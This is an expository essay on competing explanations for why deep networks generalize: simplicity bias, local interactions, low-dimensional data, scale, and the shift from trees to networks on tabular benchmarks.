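If many functions fit the training data, a network needs some bias to end up with a good one. One candidate is a bias towards small weights. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and the answer 2. The weights (2, 0), (5, −3) and (1, 1) all fit. Gradient descent from (0, 0) changes both weights equally at every step, because the inputs are equal, so it stops at (1, 1), the solution with the smallest sum of squares. Zhang and colleagues point out that gradient descent favours small weights in this way for linear models in general, although nobody designed it to.

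Deep networks favour simple functions even before training. Mingard and colleagues studied yes-or-no functions of seven bits, which have 128 possible inputs, so there are 2^128 such functions. They set a network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They measured a function's complexity K by applying a standard compression method to its list of 128 answers. The probability that the network computed a given function fell roughly as 2^(−K), while the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. These two effects cancel, so the network was about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one. Choosing uniformly at random from all 2^128 functions would almost always give a complex one.

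The cancellation has to be close, because if a function's probability fell with its complexity K only as 2^(−K/2), the functions of complexity 100 would together be about a trillion times as likely as all those of complexity 20.

Mingard and colleagues then weakened the bias by using a different activation function and larger starting weights. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no errors, which left 2^64 possible ways to answer the rest. Networks with the weaker bias made many more errors on new inputs than networks with the stronger bias when the target was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex. Fully connected networks also did worse on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 when they started with larger weights. Larger weights could affect training in other ways, but a calculation that used only the initial bias and the training data predicted the main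 trends in the seven-bit experiments.

This is the best evidence for simplicity bias because the researchers varied the bias itself. It does not involve locality, since the networks were fully connected and the seven bits have no spatial arrangement.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tested whether a network built for one kind of data can learn another. They took tables on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, turned each row into a small picture with one column per pixel, and trained convolutional networks on the pictures. Neighbouring pixels now had nothing to do with each other, but the networks still generalized well. They could also be compressed, which gives a guarantee. With probability 1 − δ, the error on new data exceeds the training error by at most

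√((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where K is roughly the length of the compressed network in bits and n is the number of examples. For 1,000 bits, 20,000 examples and 99% confidence, the limit is 13 percentage points. Goldblum and colleagues attribute nearly all of the networks' success on tables to this kind of simplicity. They also found that GPT-2 favours simple repeating sequences even with random weights.

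The weak point is the inference from a model's simplicity to its correctness. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue that classical theorems link generalization to the simplicity of a whole class of models, and that they know of no comparable theorem for a single model. A guarantee like the one above is useful only if some compressible network fits the data, which is an assumption about the world. Simplicity also depends on the language used to describe the model. The curves sin(αx) have one parameter, yet there are arbitrarily large sets of points that they can split into two groups in every possible way as α varies.

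A short description is also different from simplicity in Lin and colleagues' sense, a possible mismatch that *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) raises. If every spin and every neighbouring pair in an Ising grid of a million spins has its own random strength, the Hamiltonian is local and has degree 2, but describing it takes about three million numbers. Parity takes one line of code, but it multiplies all the inputs together. Gradient descent has great trouble with parity, so a short description can't be enough to make a function easy for a network to learn.

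### Data that vary in only a few ways

A 100 by 100 pixel picture of one dot on a black background consists of 10,000 numbers, but the dot's two coordinates determine all of them. If the answer to be learned changes gradually as the dot moves, halving the error takes about 2^2 times as many examples rather than 2^10,000. Batterman and Woodward cite evidence that networks classify real images using many orders of magnitude fewer dimensions than there are pixels.

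Low dimension can explain why fully connected networks learn from photographs at all, which built-in locality can't. Local dependence doesn't imply low dimension. For example, each spin in a very hot Ising grid interacts only with its neighbors, but the grid's million spins vary almost independently.

Low dimension can't be the whole explanation. A fixed shuffle of the pixels badly hurts convolutional networks, even though the pictures vary in just as many ways afterwards. Random labels are a problem for this account too, since they leave the pictures' dimension unchanged. As Batterman and Woodward note, a function on a low-dimensional set can still be very complicated, so the target function must also be smooth or simple. The results of Bachmann and colleagues support this. Their fully connected networks needed about seven times as many pictures to halve the removable error. If that were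 due to dimension alone, photographs would vary in fewer than three ways, which can hardly be right.

### Enough data and computing power

Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) argues that general methods that exploit more computing power eventually beat methods with human knowledge built in. Goldblum and colleagues describe a history that fits this argument. Engineers replaced hand-designed image features with convolutional networks, and then used transformers for images, text and tables. The success of transformers that treat each pixel as a token is perhaps the best example.

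More data can also change what a network learns. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, compare learning to compression, which minimizes the length of a rule plus the length of the corrections it requires. Suppose one rule takes 100 bits to describe and is right 90% of the time, and another takes 2,000 bits and is right 99% of the time. For yes-or-no labels, the corrections take about 0.47 and 0.08 bits per example, so the longer rule gives the shorter total after about 4,900 examples. Marty and colleagues found that networks moved from simple features to complex ones much as this theory predicts.

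Scale still works only if the data has structure. If every way of labelling the inputs is equally likely, every learner averages 50% accuracy on new inputs, however much data it has. No computer would be large enough to overcome the full curse of dimensionality. Scale explains why a general network can replace a specialized one, but not why a feasible number of examples is enough.

### Tables

A table of patients might have columns for age, blood pressure and postcode. The columns could go in any order, so they have no spatial neighbours. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) compared methods on 45 such datasets, with up to 10,000 training rows in the main comparison. Methods that combine many decision trees, each applying a series of tests such as whether the patient is over 60, beat four kinds of neural network,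 however long the researchers spent tuning the settings.

Batterman and Woodward use this finding as evidence for their view. They expect networks to do worse on tables because tables lack the strong local correlations of images. But some of the losing networks were fully connected, so a mismatch between local wiring and tabular data can't explain why those networks lost. Grinsztajn and colleagues found a different reason. When they smoothed the target function in the training data, the trees became much less accurate, while the networks' accuracy hardly changed. The trees had been learning abrupt changes in the function that the networks missed.

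Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, changed this bias directly. They had a computer design the activation function, which they represented as a line through about 50 adjustable points. The computer repeatedly trained networks and kept the changes that improved accuracy on held-out data. For image classification, the resulting function resembled the smooth variants of ReLU that engineers already use. For 16 tables, the new functions let networks learn more abrupt rules and match decision trees.

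Since then, networks have overtaken trees. The newest are tabular foundation models, which developers train in advance on many tables. Such a model takes a new table's labelled rows as input and predicts the missing labels without further training (*Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, 2026). *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that its strongest version beat every existing method on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 real datasets. Those methods included AutoGluon, an automated system that combines many models and had four hours for tuning. On the 99-method leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026), a model called Kumo-Tabular won about 95% of its comparisons with other methods, without tuning.

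Networks that learn from a single table have also caught up with tree-based methods. On another leaderboard in *TabAbax*, a tuned network called TabM is rated 1,171 and CatBoost, one of the best tree-based methods, 1,169. The exact order of the leading models is less certain, because *FTFM* (2026) found that rankings depend partly on how each model averages several predictions.

The 2022 result therefore shows that the standard networks of the time had a bias that suited images better than tables. It is no longer evidence that deep learning needs data like images. Networks now do well on tables because developers changed that bias, or because the networks learned a better one from other tables. This still supports the general claim that a learner has to match its data, but the match doesn't have to involve locality.

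### Code and proofs

Deep networks also write software and prove theorems, including the one on matrix multiplication that Andreas Maier reported. No physical force connects the symbols in a program or a proof either. A program can define a variable on line 10 and use it on line 900, and a step in a formal proof can cite any earlier result, however far back.

Both do have structure that a network could exploit. Programs are compositional, since a line of code usually depends on only a few others and programmers build large functions out of small ones. Related lines also tend to be close together, but mainly because people find such programs easier to read. Defenders of the argument from physics can reply that they only meant to explain images and sound. That is reasonable, but then they need a different explanation for much of what deep learning now does.

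| Account | Prediction that sets it apart | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Local interactions | Networks lose their advantage on data without neighbours | They trailed on tables in 2022 but lead in 2026 |
| Simplicity bias | Weakening the bias hurts on simple targets, even without neighbours | It did for seven-bit functions, but parity is short to describe and hard to learn |
| Low-dimensional data | A fixed shuffle of the inputs makes no difference | True of fully connected networks, false of convolutional ones |
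| Scale | With enough data, general networks catch up with specialized ones | Largely true for photographs |
| Compositional tasks | Each part needs few inputs, near or far | Fits code and proofs, but this is not a controlled test |

### Why a preference for smooth functions works

Batterman and Woodward accept that training favours smooth functions with small weights, but think this explains little until we know why such functions make correct predictions. They answer that images are smooth too, since brightness usually changes slowly except at the edges of objects. One objection is that we could describe the preference as a limit on which functions the network can learn, without mentioning the data. They reply that a network has the same preference when it trains on random labels, yet doesn't generalize from them.

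This reply is sound but incomplete, because "smooth" has two meanings here. A picture is smooth if neighbouring pixels have similar values, while a classifier is smooth if it gives similar answers for similar pictures. We can have either without the other. For example, shuffling the pixels the same way in every picture makes the pictures rough, but a classifier that first undoes the shuffle is exactly as smooth as before.

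The locality and smoothness accounts could be complementary, because local dependence in photographs can be part of the reason why a bias towards smooth functions works. Suppose we shift a photograph by one pixel. If neighbouring pixels have a correlation of 0.95, the squared difference between the original and the shifted copy is only about 5% of that between two unrelated photographs. A smooth classifier will therefore tend to give the original and the copy the same label, which is correct. If neighbouring pixels were independent, the shifted copy would be as different from the original as any other picture, and smoothness wouldn't help.

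The link doesn't hold for every task. Teney and colleagues also trained networks to give the category of each picture as a single number, so that a handwritten 4 had to produce the value 4. On the same pictures, networks now did better with activation functions that favoured more complex functions. A 4 can look much like a 9, but their outputs have to differ by five.

Mingard and colleagues, who argue for simplicity bias, also think its success must reflect something deep about the natural world, and they cite Lin and colleagues on this point. But Sterkenburg and colleagues suggest that some of the simplicity may come from how people collect and organize data. For example, the objects in CIFAR-10 are usually in the middle of the picture because of how people collected the images, not because of a law of physics.
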